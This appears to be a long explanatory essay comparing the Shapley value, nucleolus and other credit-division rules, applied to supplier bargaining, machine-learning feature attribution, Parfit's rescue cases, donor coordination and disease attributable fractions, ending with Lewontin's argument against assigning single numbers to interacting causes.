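The Shapley value meets the condition here, as it always does. A coalition that passes both tests counts twice in each pair of games, and one that passes only one test counts once, so the two pairs have the same sum. The transfer axiom is therefore what remains of additivity when every game must be a voting game. Someone who shares Luce and Raiffa's doubts about additivity has little more reason to accept the transfer axiom, because people might well bargain differently under the lenient rule.

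### What competition does to the suppliers

The lenient rule has the same structure as the two-supplier game, with You in A's place. The Shapley value gives A 66.7 of the 100 dollars and each supplier 16.7, but this division is not in the core. A and $B_1$ would together receive only 83.3 dollars, but they can earn 100 without $B_2$, so both could do better by dropping $B_2$.

The same argument excludes every division that pays a supplier anything. A and $B_1$ must together receive at least 100 dollars, which is all there is, so nothing is left for $B_2$. The same holds for A and $B_2$, so nothing is left for $B_1$. The core therefore contains only the division in which A gets everything. The nucleolus always lies in the core when the core is not empty, so it also gives A all 100 dollars.

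This division equals the removal effects, which are 100 for A and zero for each supplier. In the core, no player's share can exceed their removal effect, so when the removal effects add up to the whole outcome, each player's share must equal their removal effect. At the lemonade stand, the removal effects add up to far more than the outcome, and the nucleolus gives You 103.33 dollars even though your removal effect is 250.

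Building the game from its joint surpluses shows how the nucleolus breaks additivity. The surpluses are 100 dollars for A with each supplier and −100 dollars for all three. Adding a special order worth 100 dollars cancels the negative surplus, so the regular product plus the special order equals the sum of the two pair games.

| Game | Nucleolus: A | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular product | 100 | 0 | 0 |
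| Special order | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Settled separately | 133.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| A and $B_1$ produce 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A and $B_2$ produce 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Settled separately | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Everything in one game | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Both pairs of games add up to the same combined game, so an additive rule would have to give A the same total for each pair. The nucleolus gives A 33.3 dollars more when the regular product stands alone, because the suppliers compete only in that case. The Shapley value gives 100, 50 and 50 throughout, so the two rules divide the combined game identically but differ in how competition affects the suppliers' credit for the regular product.

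Critics of additivity can say that the nucleolus fits how markets work. If A offers $B_1$ ten dollars, $B_2$ will supply the part for nine, and the price falls until neither supplier earns anything. Moretti and Patrone defend the Shapley value as an expected outcome, which need not be a division the parties would agree to. Their point may be clearer if the suppliers can collude. If they bargained as one party, A would need them as much as they needed A, and an equal split would give them 50 dollars together. The nucleolus leaves out this possibility and gives them nothing. The Shapley value gives them 33.3 dollars together, which would be a reasonable forecast for someone who doesn't know whether they will collude.

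The nucleolus is harder to justify as a way to divide credit for past work. It gives the two suppliers no credit, even though the product can't exist without a part from one of them and removing both would lose the whole 100 dollars. If $B_2$ had never opened for business, $B_1$ would have received 50 dollars for the same part.

### Where the nucleolus and the Shapley value part ways

The nucleolus can differ from the Shapley value in the two-supplier game only because the negative surplus there involves all three contributors. Delbianco and Tohmé proved that the two are equal whenever every surplus belongs to a single contributor or a pair, whether the surpluses are positive or negative.

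The proof divides the contributors into two sides. Under the Shapley value, each side gets its own worth (what it can earn alone) plus half of every surplus between one of its members and someone on the other side. Both sides therefore receive the same amount above their own worth, or below it if the surpluses between them are negative on balance. Any division that gives one side more gives the other less, leaving that other side worse off relative to its worth. This holds for every way of forming two sides, so no other division can improve on the Shapley value by the standard that defines the nucleolus.

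At the lemonade stand, 120 dollars of the earnings require all three friends, and the rest require at most two. Without those 120 dollars, the stand would earn 160 dollars, and the Shapley value and the nucleolus would both give 80 to You and 40 each to Emma and Liam. Including them adds 40 dollars to each share under the Shapley value, but 23.33 for You, 53.33 for Emma and 43.33 for Liam under the nucleolus.

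This happens because the three-way surplus is so large that individuals now have the largest shortfalls. The nucleolus minimises the largest shortfall by giving each friend 73.33 dollars on top of what they earn alone. It no longer matters that You work well with both Emma and Liam, while they don't work well with each other. If the 60-dollar surplus came from Emma and Liam instead of from You and Liam, and the total stayed at 280 dollars, nobody's share would change.

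How much this matters in practice depends on the game. Delbianco and Tohmé's linear model of the prices of 807 mobile phones has only pairwise surpluses, so the two rules agree. The core alone allows customer ratings to have anything from 30% to 63% of the credit for the variance of the predictions in that model.

Their forecaster of retail orders, with its surpluses among up to five features, gives a different picture.

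| Share of the variance of the forecasts | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.434 | 0.322 |
| Store | 0.201 | 0.155 |
| Unit price | 0.169 | 0.093 |
| Margin | −0.197 | −0.011 |

The largest difference is 0.19 of the variance, for the margin. Any two of price, cost and margin determine the third, so their information overlaps, and under the nucleolus the margin counts as a feature whose variation offsets that of the others. Delbianco and Tohmé also tried to save work by approximating the game with only pairwise surpluses. The approximation explained about 90% of the variation in the worths, but its nucleolus was off by 0.17 to 0.18 because the nucleolus of a pairwise game equals its Shapley value.

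The core of this game is empty, so every division gives some group of features less than the group's value on its own. The largest shortfall is 61% of the total variance under the nucleolus and 79% under the Shapley value. Deleting features in the order of their nucleolus shares changed the predictions by 0.412 on average, slightly more than the 0.380 for the Shapley order. Random orders averaged 0.325. But the forecaster had no predictive skill on new data, so these results are evidence about how the rules divide a complicated game, not about what drives retail orders.

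A defender of the Shapley value can also question whether a division among features needs to be in the core. The strongest reason for wanting a division in the core is that a group of contributors who get too little can leave, as a supplier can by taking the part elsewhere. That reason doesn't apply to variables, because a variable such as store number can't leave the model.

### Dividing surpluses in proportion to solo worth

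The proportional Shapley value of Béal and colleagues stays much closer to Shapley's own rule. It starts from the same joint surpluses but divides each one in proportion to what its members earn alone:

$$\varphi^{\text{prop}}_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{v(\{i\})}{\sum_{j \in T} v(\{j\})}\, \Delta(T)$$

At the lemonade stand, you earn 30 dollars alone, Emma 20 and Liam 10. If joint earnings are split in proportion to these amounts, you get 24 of the extra 40 dollars that you and Emma make together, 45 of the extra 60 that you and Liam make, and 60 of the extra 120 that require all three of you. With your own 30, your total is 159 dollars.

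Béal and colleagues motivate the rule with an example, building on a model by Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, in which farmers pool their land and labour. Output depends on how many people work and what fraction of the total land they have. Suppose one farmer owns 75 acres and another owns 25. Alone they would grow crops worth 60 and 20 dollars, and together they grow 120 dollars' worth. The proportional rule divides the surplus of 40 dollars in a ratio of three to one, so the farmers get 90 and 30 dollars, in proportion to their land. Béal and colleagues prove that the payments are proportional to land for any number of farmers. The Shapley value gives these two farmers 80 and 40 dollars, so the smaller landowner gets a third of the crop's value for contributing a quarter of the land and half of the labour.

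The rule keeps more of Shapley's structure than the nucleolus does. It satisfies a version of balanced contributions, in which the amounts two people lose from each other's departure are proportional to their solo worths. If Emma left the lemonade stand, You would lose 84 dollars, and if You left, she would lose 56, which matches the ratio of their solo worths, 30 to 20. The rule is also additive across games in which the solo worths have the same ratios, because the weights are then the same. Additivity fails only when those ratios differ, as they did for A and B on their two days of work.

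The rule can't divide the firm's 100 dollars, because it needs nonzero solo worths and neither A nor any supplier earns anything alone. Very small solo worths cause almost as much trouble. Suppose A and the suppliers also have tiny side incomes unrelated to the product.

| Side income of A | Side income of each supplier | A's total, proportional rule | A's total, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
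| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 66.68 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 100.98 | 67.67 |

Under the proportional rule, a few coins of side income determine whether A gets almost none of the 100 dollars or almost all of them. Additivity looks much better here than it did for the two contracts, because the side incomes are unrelated to the product and the Shapley value adds to A's total exactly what A earned from them. The proportional rule is most plausible when solo worth measures something, such as land, that everyone accepts as a claim on the joint surplus.

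### When the contributors are features of a model

Kumar and colleagues consider what would happen if explanations of machine-learning models dropped additivity but kept the other axioms. One rule this would allow gives nothing to features that never matter and splits the prediction equally among the rest. In a linear model, a feature with a coefficient of 100 would then get the same credit as a feature with a coefficient of 1. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for getting meaningful numbers out of an additive model.

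They then argue that the Shapley value does no better on other models, such as one that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected prediction is zero, so only the full set of features has any worth. For three features with values of 1, 2 and 50, the prediction is 100, and each feature is credited with 33.3 despite the difference in size.

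The example is sound, but efficiency and symmetry are enough to require equal shares, without additivity, because the features in the game that Kumar and colleagues construct are symmetric. The nucleolus would also give equal shares. A critic who finds the equal split unhelpful has to change how the worths are defined or give up either efficiency or symmetry.

### Different games with the same shares

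Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against additivity in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They want to rank contributors, for instance to find the features that matter most for a prediction. They score a ranking by adding the contributors one at a time, starting from the top, and summing the worth of the group at each step, so the score is higher when the worth rises earlier. If the game is additive, ranking contributors by their solo worths gives the highest possible score.

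In other games, Shapley values can be a poor guide. Suppose the lemonade stand has a new source of income that pays 60 dollars if exactly one of Emma and Liam is present and nothing if both or neither are. The first of them to arrive adds 60 dollars, and the second loses it. Each contributes zero on average over all orders, so the Shapley values are still 120, 80 and 80, but the scores of the rankings change a great deal.

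| Ranking | Original stand | With the new income |
|---|---|---|
| You, Liam, Emma | 410 | 470 |
| You, Emma, Liam | 400 | 460 |
| Emma, You, Liam | 390 | 510 |
| Liam, You, Emma | 390 | 510 |
| Emma, Liam, You | 330 | 390 |
| Liam, Emma, You | 320 | 380 |

At the original stand, it was best to start with You, the person with the largest share, but now it is best to start with Emma or Liam. Emma's removal effect has fallen from 180 dollars to 120, and Liam's from 190 to 130, but their credit has not changed.

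Li and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With three or more contributors, one can sort all the possible rankings into at least two groups so that, for any game and any chosen group, adding a suitable second game moves every best ranking into that group without changing any Shapley value. Everybody's Shapley value in the added game is zero, so by additivity it changes nobody's share. Many such games exist because a game with ten contributors has 1,023 worths and only ten shares.

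One reply is that any rule with one number per contributor must give the same numbers to many different games. Even one of Li and colleagues' replacement rules gives three contributors 2, 1 and 1 whether the two pairs that include the first contributor are worth 3, 5 or anything in between. Additivity makes the problem more systematic, because a change that doesn't affect the shares in one game doesn't affect them in any game. But the removal effect is additive too, so this is no reason to prefer it.

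### Two best rankings that add up to the worst

Li and colleagues' second argument is an example with four contributors and two games. In each game, ranking the contributors by their Shapley values gives the highest possible score. Li and colleagues then add the two games.

| Contributor | Shapley value, first game | Second game | Combined game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.00 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −3.67 | 0.42 | −3.25 |
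| 3 | −0.33 | −2.42 | −2.75 |
| 4 | 2.00 | −3.25 | −1.25 |

The first game ranks the contributors 4, 3, 2, 1 and the second ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. In the combined game, the Shapley values give the ranking 1, 4, 3, 2, which has the lowest score of all.

| Ranking | Score, first game | Score, second game | Score, combined game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 (best) | −19 | −9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −22 | 9 (best) | −13 |
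| 1, 4, 3, 2 | −15 | −15 | −30 (worst) |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 (best) |

The empty coalition has a nonzero worth in these games, but subtracting that worth from every coalition's worth would change neither the shares nor the order of the scores. Li and colleagues found the example instantly by random search and report that there are many more. They take it as a warning against the common practice of adding up a contributor's shares from several games.

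The example shows that the Shapley value can rank contributors very badly when interactions are strong, but it is weaker evidence against additivity. The Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally, is also additive, but in the combined game it ties contributors 1 and 3 at the top and 2 and 4 at the bottom. Depending on how one breaks the ties, that ranking scores between −7 and −2, close to the best. Shapley's weights therefore cause the failure in this game, though a search could presumably find games where the Banzhaf index fails badly instead.

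### Fitting an additive game

The replacement rules that Li and colleagues propose look for the additive game that comes closest to the real one. They choose a constant $b$ and one number $x_i$ per contributor to make

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \left| v(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} x_i \right|^p$$

as small as possible, and $x_i$ becomes the credit of contributor $i$. The exponent $p$ determines how heavily large errors count. With $p = 2$, the rule is the Banzhaf index. As $p$ grows, the largest errors matter more and more, and in the limit the rule minimises only the largest one. For every exponent above 1, the rule treats symmetric contributors alike and gives nothing to null players. With three or more contributors, it is additive only for $p = 2$.

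At the lemonade stand, the limiting rule gives 136.67 dollars to You, 66.67 to Emma and 76.67 to Liam. It ranks Liam ahead of Emma, which gives the best score of 410, whereas the Shapley value leaves them tied. The removal effect, which is additive, also puts Liam ahead. These amounts happen to sum to 280, but the rules don't guarantee efficiency, so the friends couldn't rely on them to divide the till.

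Li and colleagues tested their rules on 12 datasets. For each, they trained a small model of five decision trees and ranked its features for 100 individual predictions. They compared six rules that aren't additive with eleven that are, namely the Banzhaf index and ten members of a family that includes the Shapley value. A non-additive rule had the highest average score on 10 of the 12 datasets. The margin was large on a few (2.59 against 1.85 on images of letters) and negligible on others (3.38 against 3.37 on credit data).

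These figures compare the best of several rules on each side, and no single rule won everywhere. Changing only the exponent is a cleaner test. The rule with $p = 5$ scored higher than the Banzhaf index, which has $p = 2$, on 11 of the 12 datasets, but the rule with $p = 1.5$, which also isn't additive, scored lower than the Banzhaf index on 10 of them. So the rankings improved when the rule put more weight on the coalitions that an additive game fits worst. Additivity rules out that weighting, but giving up additivity was not enough by itself to improve the rankings.

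## The case for measuring contributors by what their removal would change

Someone deciding whether to join a group needs to know how joining would change the outcome. On one view, that is all they need to know, because people should judge a choice by the difference it makes and not by their share of the credit, even if that share is fair.

The philosopher Parfit gave this view its best-known defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake discussed in its chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is thinking that each member of a group does an equal share of the good the group does.

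### Two rescues

Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift can bring them up if four people stand on a platform to weigh down its levers. Four people are on their way. A fifth, Ruth, could join them, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she joins, five people save a hundred, so her share of the credit is 20 lives rather than the 10 she would get by going elsewhere. If she wants the largest share, she goes to the platform, where she isn't needed, and the ten people die.

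In Parfit's second case, only Ruth and three others can reach the platform, and the hundred people die unless all four go. Ruth could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so if she chooses by her share, she goes elsewhere, and fifty more people die than if she had joined.

| | Lives saved in all | Ruth's share | Her removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rescue: she joins | 100 | 20 | 0 |
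| First rescue: she goes elsewhere | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Second rescue: she joins | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Second rescue: she goes elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The shares in the table are also Shapley values. The people on the platform are symmetric, so they get equal amounts, and anyone Ruth saves alone counts entirely towards her total. In both cases, she makes the worse choice if she uses her Shapley value to decide and the better one if she uses her removal effect.

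Parfit considers two repairs to the shares, subtracting whatever Ruth takes from the others and adding whatever she gives them. In the first rescue, her arrival lowers each of the four other shares from 25 to 20, so she gets 20 − 4 × 5 = 0. In the second, the other three would save nobody without her, so she gets 25 + 75 = 100. These corrected figures are her removal effects. Casajus and Huettner's decomposition uses the same sum, so any efficient rule for the shares would lead to the same figures. Parfit concludes that we should compare everything that people would gain and lose after each possible act, however many others had a part in it.

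Parfit's view in *Reasons and Persons* is still disputed. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends it against the philosopher Leif Wenar, who doubted that a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a child from malaria, because the people who developed the nets and the mother who used one also played a part. The essay replies that the child would have died without the donation, so the donor should count a whole life. A reader points out below the essay that Wenar may have been asking who deserves credit rather than what a donor should do. Parfit's rescues concern only what to do. Ruth shouldn't choose by her share, but a mine owner could still use shares to divide a reward among the people on the platform.

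### A Shapley value that follows the total

Sempere (2020) replies in *Shapley Values II* that the Shapley value gives the right answer in both rescues if one sets up the game differently. In his version of the first rescue, any four people save 100, any smaller group that includes Ruth saves 10, and any smaller group without her saves nobody. All five together save 100 if Ruth joins the others and 110 if she goes elsewhere. Her Shapley value is then (10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 0)/5 = 26 if she joins and (10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 10)/5 = 28 if she goes elsewhere. In the second rescue, the same method gives her 62.5 if she joins and 50 if she doesn't.

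These answers are correct, but Ruth doesn't need to divide the credit to reach them. Her two options differ only in the worth of the full group, and with five contributors the Shapley formula gives each of them a fifth of any change in that worth. Everyone's value, including hers, therefore rises whenever the total does. She could skip the other 30 coalitions and compare the totals, 110 and 100, as Parfit recommends.

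### Two donors and fifteen units of good

The dispute matters most in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Many of them estimate their impact by asking what would have happened without them. In his 2019 essay, Sempere argues that this method counts the same good twice and can lead a group to a worse result.

Alice and Bob each have 1,000 dollars to give away. A joint project costs 2,000 dollars and produces 15 units of good, but it produces nothing if only half the money arrives. Each could instead fund a separate 1,000-dollar project that produces 10 units.

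| Total good | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own | 10 | 20 |

If two funders both support a joint project that produces 15 units, each has a removal effect of 15, so the effects add up to 30. If they fund separate projects, each has a removal effect of 10. A funder who chooses the option with the larger removal effect would seem to prefer 15 units in total to 20. Each funder's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, which favours the separate projects. Sempere also imagines twenty people who can either produce 100 units together, if nobody drops out, or 10 units each. Each person's removal effect is 100 when they work together and 10 when they work separately, while the Shapley values are 5 and 10.

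Critics answer that the figures of 15 and 10 belong to different situations, and Alice can't move from one to the other without changing Bob's decision. If Bob is funding the joint project, the total is 15 if she joins him and 10 if she funds her own, so she should join him. If he is funding his own project, the total is 10 if she funds the joint project and 20 if she funds her own, so she should fund her own. In both cases, her removal effect is higher for the option with the larger total. If she doesn't know what Bob will do, the joint project has the higher expected total only if the probability that he funds it is above two thirds.

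Alice and Bob can still go wrong if each expects the other to choose the joint project. Both then fund it, and neither can improve the outcome alone, although together they could have produced five more units. Parfit treats such cases as a second reason to look beyond single acts. Someone who did the best they could, given what others did, may still have failed to do what they should if they could have persuaded their group to do something better. Alice should therefore call Bob, so that they can decide together between producing 15 units and 20, with no separate effects to add up.

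*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the bolder claim that every such counterexample disappears once one thinks carefully about what the others would do. It considers four people who can save 100 lives together or 50 each alone. If one leaves the group and the others then leave too, they save 200, so leaving is right. But if the other three would stay, one person leaving means that 50 people are saved instead of 100. Each person is then right to stay, even though the group saves half as many people as it could. All four choose correctly by considering what their own removal would change, but the group still needs some way to coordinate.

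### When the other person has already decided

Choosing by shares could have led Alice and Bob to the better outcome without talking to each other, but it fails when one of them has already acted. In the 2020 essay, Sempere quotes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose Bob has already given his 1,000 dollars to the joint project. Alice compares her Shapley value of 7.5 from joining him with 10 from her own project and funds her own, so the total is 10 instead of 15. Ord suggests treating settled decisions as fixed and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. If only Alice is still deciding, her Shapley value equals her removal effect, and she correctly chooses the joint project.

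Sempere worries that this would reward people for committing early. Bob could pay half the cost of a favourite project and wait for Alice to complete it. But Alice can account for that danger without using shares. If completing Bob's project would encourage other donors to do the same, the money they would divert is part of the difference her choice makes.

A donor can also face the opposite problem, that someone else is about to pay. Suppose a donor can give 5,000 dollars to one of two programmes. The first would save three lives with that amount but has no use for more, and there is a 99.9% chance that another donor will fund it anyway. The second would save one life with the same amount and has no other donor.

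| Where the donor gives | Expected lives saved in all | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme with another donor | 3 | 0.003 | about 1.5 |
| The programme without one | 3.997 | 1 | 1 |

Either donor could fund the first programme alone, so each gets credit for about 1.5 of the three lives it saves. A donor who maximises their Shapley value funds that programme, and as a result almost one fewer life is saved in expectation.

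These figures assume that the other donor's money would do no good elsewhere. If the other donor sees the first gift and gives to the second programme instead, the two choices are almost exactly equal. Calculating a removal effect therefore requires predicting where other people's money would go, and those people may be making predictions too. Sempere describes a case from 2014, when GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, thought that a charity called SCI should receive 6 million dollars. A donor who preferred up to 8 million planned to give 1 million. If the donor announced the gift, GiveWell would recommend about a million less from others, and SCI would still end up with 6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would get 7 million. The donor therefore had a reason to hide the gift from GiveWell, even though they broadly shared the same aims. Sempere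 proposes that the two parties divide the gains from cooperation equally.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* generalises this complaint. It argues that effective altruists should cooperate with other funders instead of trying to leave them to pay, and it recommends using the Shapley value to assess joint work. A reader tests this recommendation in the discussion below the essay, using the example of three teams that might develop a vaccine. Each team costs 2 units and has an independent 50% chance of success. If at least one team succeeds, the total benefit is 8 units, regardless of how many do.

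| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected gain after costs | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 | −1 |

With three teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which is more than zero, so all three go ahead, even though adding the third halves the expected gain. The result can be worse if each team decides separately by its own removal effect. If each assumes that the other two will try, each calculates an effect of −1 and stays out, and no vaccine is made. The teams need to agree on who will try. The essay's author eventually accepted that the Shapley value was the wrong tool, but objected that telling people to model others better "completely avoids the problem of how to cooperate".

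### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Defenders of removal effects argue that there is no reason to add them together, so it is not an accounting error if two contributors' effects sum to 30 for a project worth 15. If two of three judges vote for a speaker in a debate, the speaker needed both votes to win, but there was still only one victory.

Epidemiologists routinely measure removal effects as a share of the total. A risk factor's attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would disappear if that factor were absent and the others stayed the same. Because each calculation leaves the other risks in place, the fractions for one disease can add up to more than 100%, as *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* explains. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives sums of almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease and 133% for lung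 cancer, and warns against simply adding the fractions.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives an example with five risk factors for death from oesophageal cancer. The fractions of deaths attributed to them are 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 18.6% for high body mass, 19.0% for eating little fruit and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%. The paper describes this sum as hard to interpret and estimates how many deaths depend on each combination of factors, which also accounts for the excess over 100%.

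| Number of the five factors that a death depends on | Share of deaths | Times counted | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 41.9% | 1 | 41.9% |
| Two | 25.1% | 2 | 50.2% |
| Three | 6.8% | 3 | 20.4% |
| Four | 0.8% | 4 | 3.2% |
| Five | 0.03% | 5 | 0.2% |
| Sum, apart from rounding | 100% | | 115.8% |

If a death depends on both smoking and alcohol, preventing either would prevent the death, so it counts towards both smoking's fraction and alcohol's. The Shapley value would instead split each death equally among the factors it depends on, which gives smoking about 27%. A health ministry that wants to know what share of the deaths it would prevent by ending smoking needs the 39.1% figure. Ending both smoking and drinking requires a separate calculation, which gives about 58% on the paper's assumptions, rather than the 71% from adding the two fractions.

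*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes the overlap as an advantage, because a disease with several causes can offer several opportunities for prevention. But an excess can also come from a faulty formula. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both, so no case has both as causes. The standard formula gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, although the two exposures together account for only 44.4% of cases. The fractions are too high because the formula for each exposure treats everyone else as having the lowest risk, including the people with the other exposure. Removing the exposures one at a time would prevent 11.1% and 33.3% of cases, which add up to the correct 44.4%.

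### When nobody makes a difference

Removal effects that sum to zero are harder to defend. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so each has a removal effect of zero, as Newton and Leibniz did, and it seems that neither did any harm.

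Parfit answered in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. If neither of two shooters, X and Y, had fired, the victim would have lived, so removing both would have prevented one death. To exclude bystanders, Parfit defined the group that together causes a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire doesn't belong to the smallest such group.

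This works for the two shooters, but it has a problem if five people stand on the platform when four are enough to save the miners. The miners would have died if any two of the five had left, so there are ten smallest groups instead of one. Parfit noticed this and added that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that they believe is already too large, or would be if they joined. Ruth can use this to decide whether to join, but it doesn't determine which of the five saved the miners.

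Suppose that someone also has to operate the lift. The operator alone could have prevented the rescue, so the smallest group consists of the operator and no longer includes the five people on the platform. They are excluded for the same reason that suppliers of a replaceable part would be, even though the lift could not have moved if all five had been gone. The Shapley value credits the operator with 33.3 lives and each of the others with 13.3.

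Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, doubts that the set of acts does the harm in such cases. On his account, X's act can be wrong because of its own causal connection to the death, namely its tendency to bring that death about, even though the victim would have died anyway. This avoids the search for the right group, but it gives up the idea that the effect of removing an act measures everything that matters about its consequences.

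In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took back his earlier answer. He wrote that "the mistake was mine", because we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He now asked what each person had reason to believe at the time. If X and Y knew nothing of each other, each expected to kill someone who would otherwise live, and both acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, since that made the other more likely to fire. In the only remaining case, each was certain, without any agreement, that the other would shoot, and Parfit thought that blame then depends on why they fired.

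Considering expected effects also changes the advice to Ruth. In Parfit's first rescue, she knows that four others will be on the platform. Suppose instead that each has an independent 90% chance of getting there. The chance that exactly three arrive is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 29%, and in that case Ruth's weight saves a hundred people. Her expected effect is about 29 lives, so she should go to the platform rather than save ten people elsewhere. She should leave the miners to the others only if each of them is more than about 97% reliable. If all five turn up, her removal effect will be zero, but she will still have made the right choice.

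Elections work the same way. After a landslide, no single vote made a difference. But before an election, Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large, close American state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding who becomes president. Since the result affects 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit each person would get from that candidate winning, which may well justify going to vote.

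The same reasoning applies to harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of an AI model, GPT-2, where the first release does 10 million units of damage and the rest add nothing. Removing any one person would change nothing, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units of damage. If nine people have already released the model and a tenth would gain 500,000 units by doing so, the tenth release does no further damage, and refusing because of the Shapley value gives up the gain for nothing. But "someone else would have done it" excuses a release only if the person has good reason to be almost sure of it. If there is more than a 5% chance that the other nine will all hold back, the expected damage exceeds the gain.

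Expected effects help with decisions and blame, but they don't determine how to divide a reward afterwards. Sempere asks how to split a million-dollar bounty between X and Y, who shot the victim simultaneously. Under the Shapley value, each gets half. If they were paid by their individual removal effects, neither would get anything, because either shot alone would have killed the victim. Removing both would have saved the victim, but that joint effect doesn't determine how much each is due.

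## The case against one number per contributor

The facts about the two shots don't determine how X and Y should divide the bounty. A sceptic would say the same about most joint outcomes. On this view, when contributors interact, there is no fact about how much of the result was due to each, so no single number, including the Shapley value, can measure it.

### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave a well-known version of the argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), which compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. When causes interact, Lewontin writes, "it becomes conceptually impossible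 to assign quantitative values" to them for a single event.

The first wall is an additive game. If the men lay 300 and 200 bricks, each man's count is both his credit and the number of bricks that would be lost without him. At the second wall, neither man can build anything alone, so the whole wall is a joint surplus. The Shapley value gives each man half the credit, although removing either one would lose the entire wall. At the lemonade stand, the friends could earn a total of 60 of the 280 dollars by working separately. Lewontin's argument applies to the other 220 dollars, which they earn only by working together.

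In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober considers a particle subject to both gravity and an electrical force. We can say how much of its acceleration comes from each force, because each has the same effect as it would alone and the effects add up. Genes and environment don't combine like this, since a plant with no genes or no environment has no height.

Lewontin thought that scientists had avoided this problem by changing the question. Instead of asking how much of a plant's height is due to its genes, they ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes. The usual method, analysis of variance, divides the variation into a part for genes, a part for environment and a part for their interaction. But those parts don't predict what would happen if one source of variation were gone. Suppose a farmer grows equal numbers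 of two varieties, with these heights in centimetres:

| Weather | Share of fields | Variety 1 | Variety 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 10% | 50 | 40 |
| Mild | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| Warm | 10% | 50 | 60 |

The variance of height is 10. Both varieties average 50 centimetres, so the analysis assigns nothing to variety, 5 to weather and 5 to their interaction. Yet planting only variety 1 would eliminate the variance, and planting only variety 2 would double it to 20. Growing both varieties only in warm conditions would raise the variance to 25, even though the weather would no longer vary.

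Lewontin argues that predicting such changes requires what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of worths is the equivalent for the lemonade stand.

### The equal split as a convention

Defenders can answer that the Shapley value follows from axioms and isn't an arbitrary choice. The sceptic doubts the step that uses the symmetry axiom, which divides each joint surplus equally because the table of worths shows no difference between the people who produce it. Having no reason to favour either You or Emma doesn't show that each of you caused half.

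Suppose you spend three hours on the posters, Liam spends two looking for sugar and Emma spends one writing out the recipe. If the three of you divide each joint surplus in proportion to hours, you get 156 dollars, Liam gets 74 and Emma gets 50. This rule is efficient, gives nothing to null players and is additive as long as the hours stay fixed. Choosing it moves 36 dollars to you without changing anyone's removal effect.

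Researchers who explain machine-learning models have also made different choices. In their 2020 critique of Shapley explanations, Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Under this proposal, a feature that fully determines another can receive all the credit for what they have in common.

Their critique also takes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. In a beetle with both, the temperature was necessary for the long wings but neither mutation was, so Lipton thinks the temperature is the better explanation. The case has the same structure as the firm with two suppliers, and the Shapley value would give two thirds of the credit to the temperature and a sixth to each mutation. Those fractions rank the temperature first,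 but it is hard to see what "two thirds" adds to the statement that the long wings would not have grown without it.

### When somebody has to be paid

The three friends still have to divide the 280 dollars in the till, even if no causal fact determines the shares, and some divisions are fairer than others. The arguments from bookkeeping and balanced contributions concern fair treatment and don't assume that anyone caused exactly 43% of the takings. The symmetry axiom is also easier to defend as a principle of fairness, because if nothing relevant distinguishes two people, the one who gets less has a reasonable complaint.

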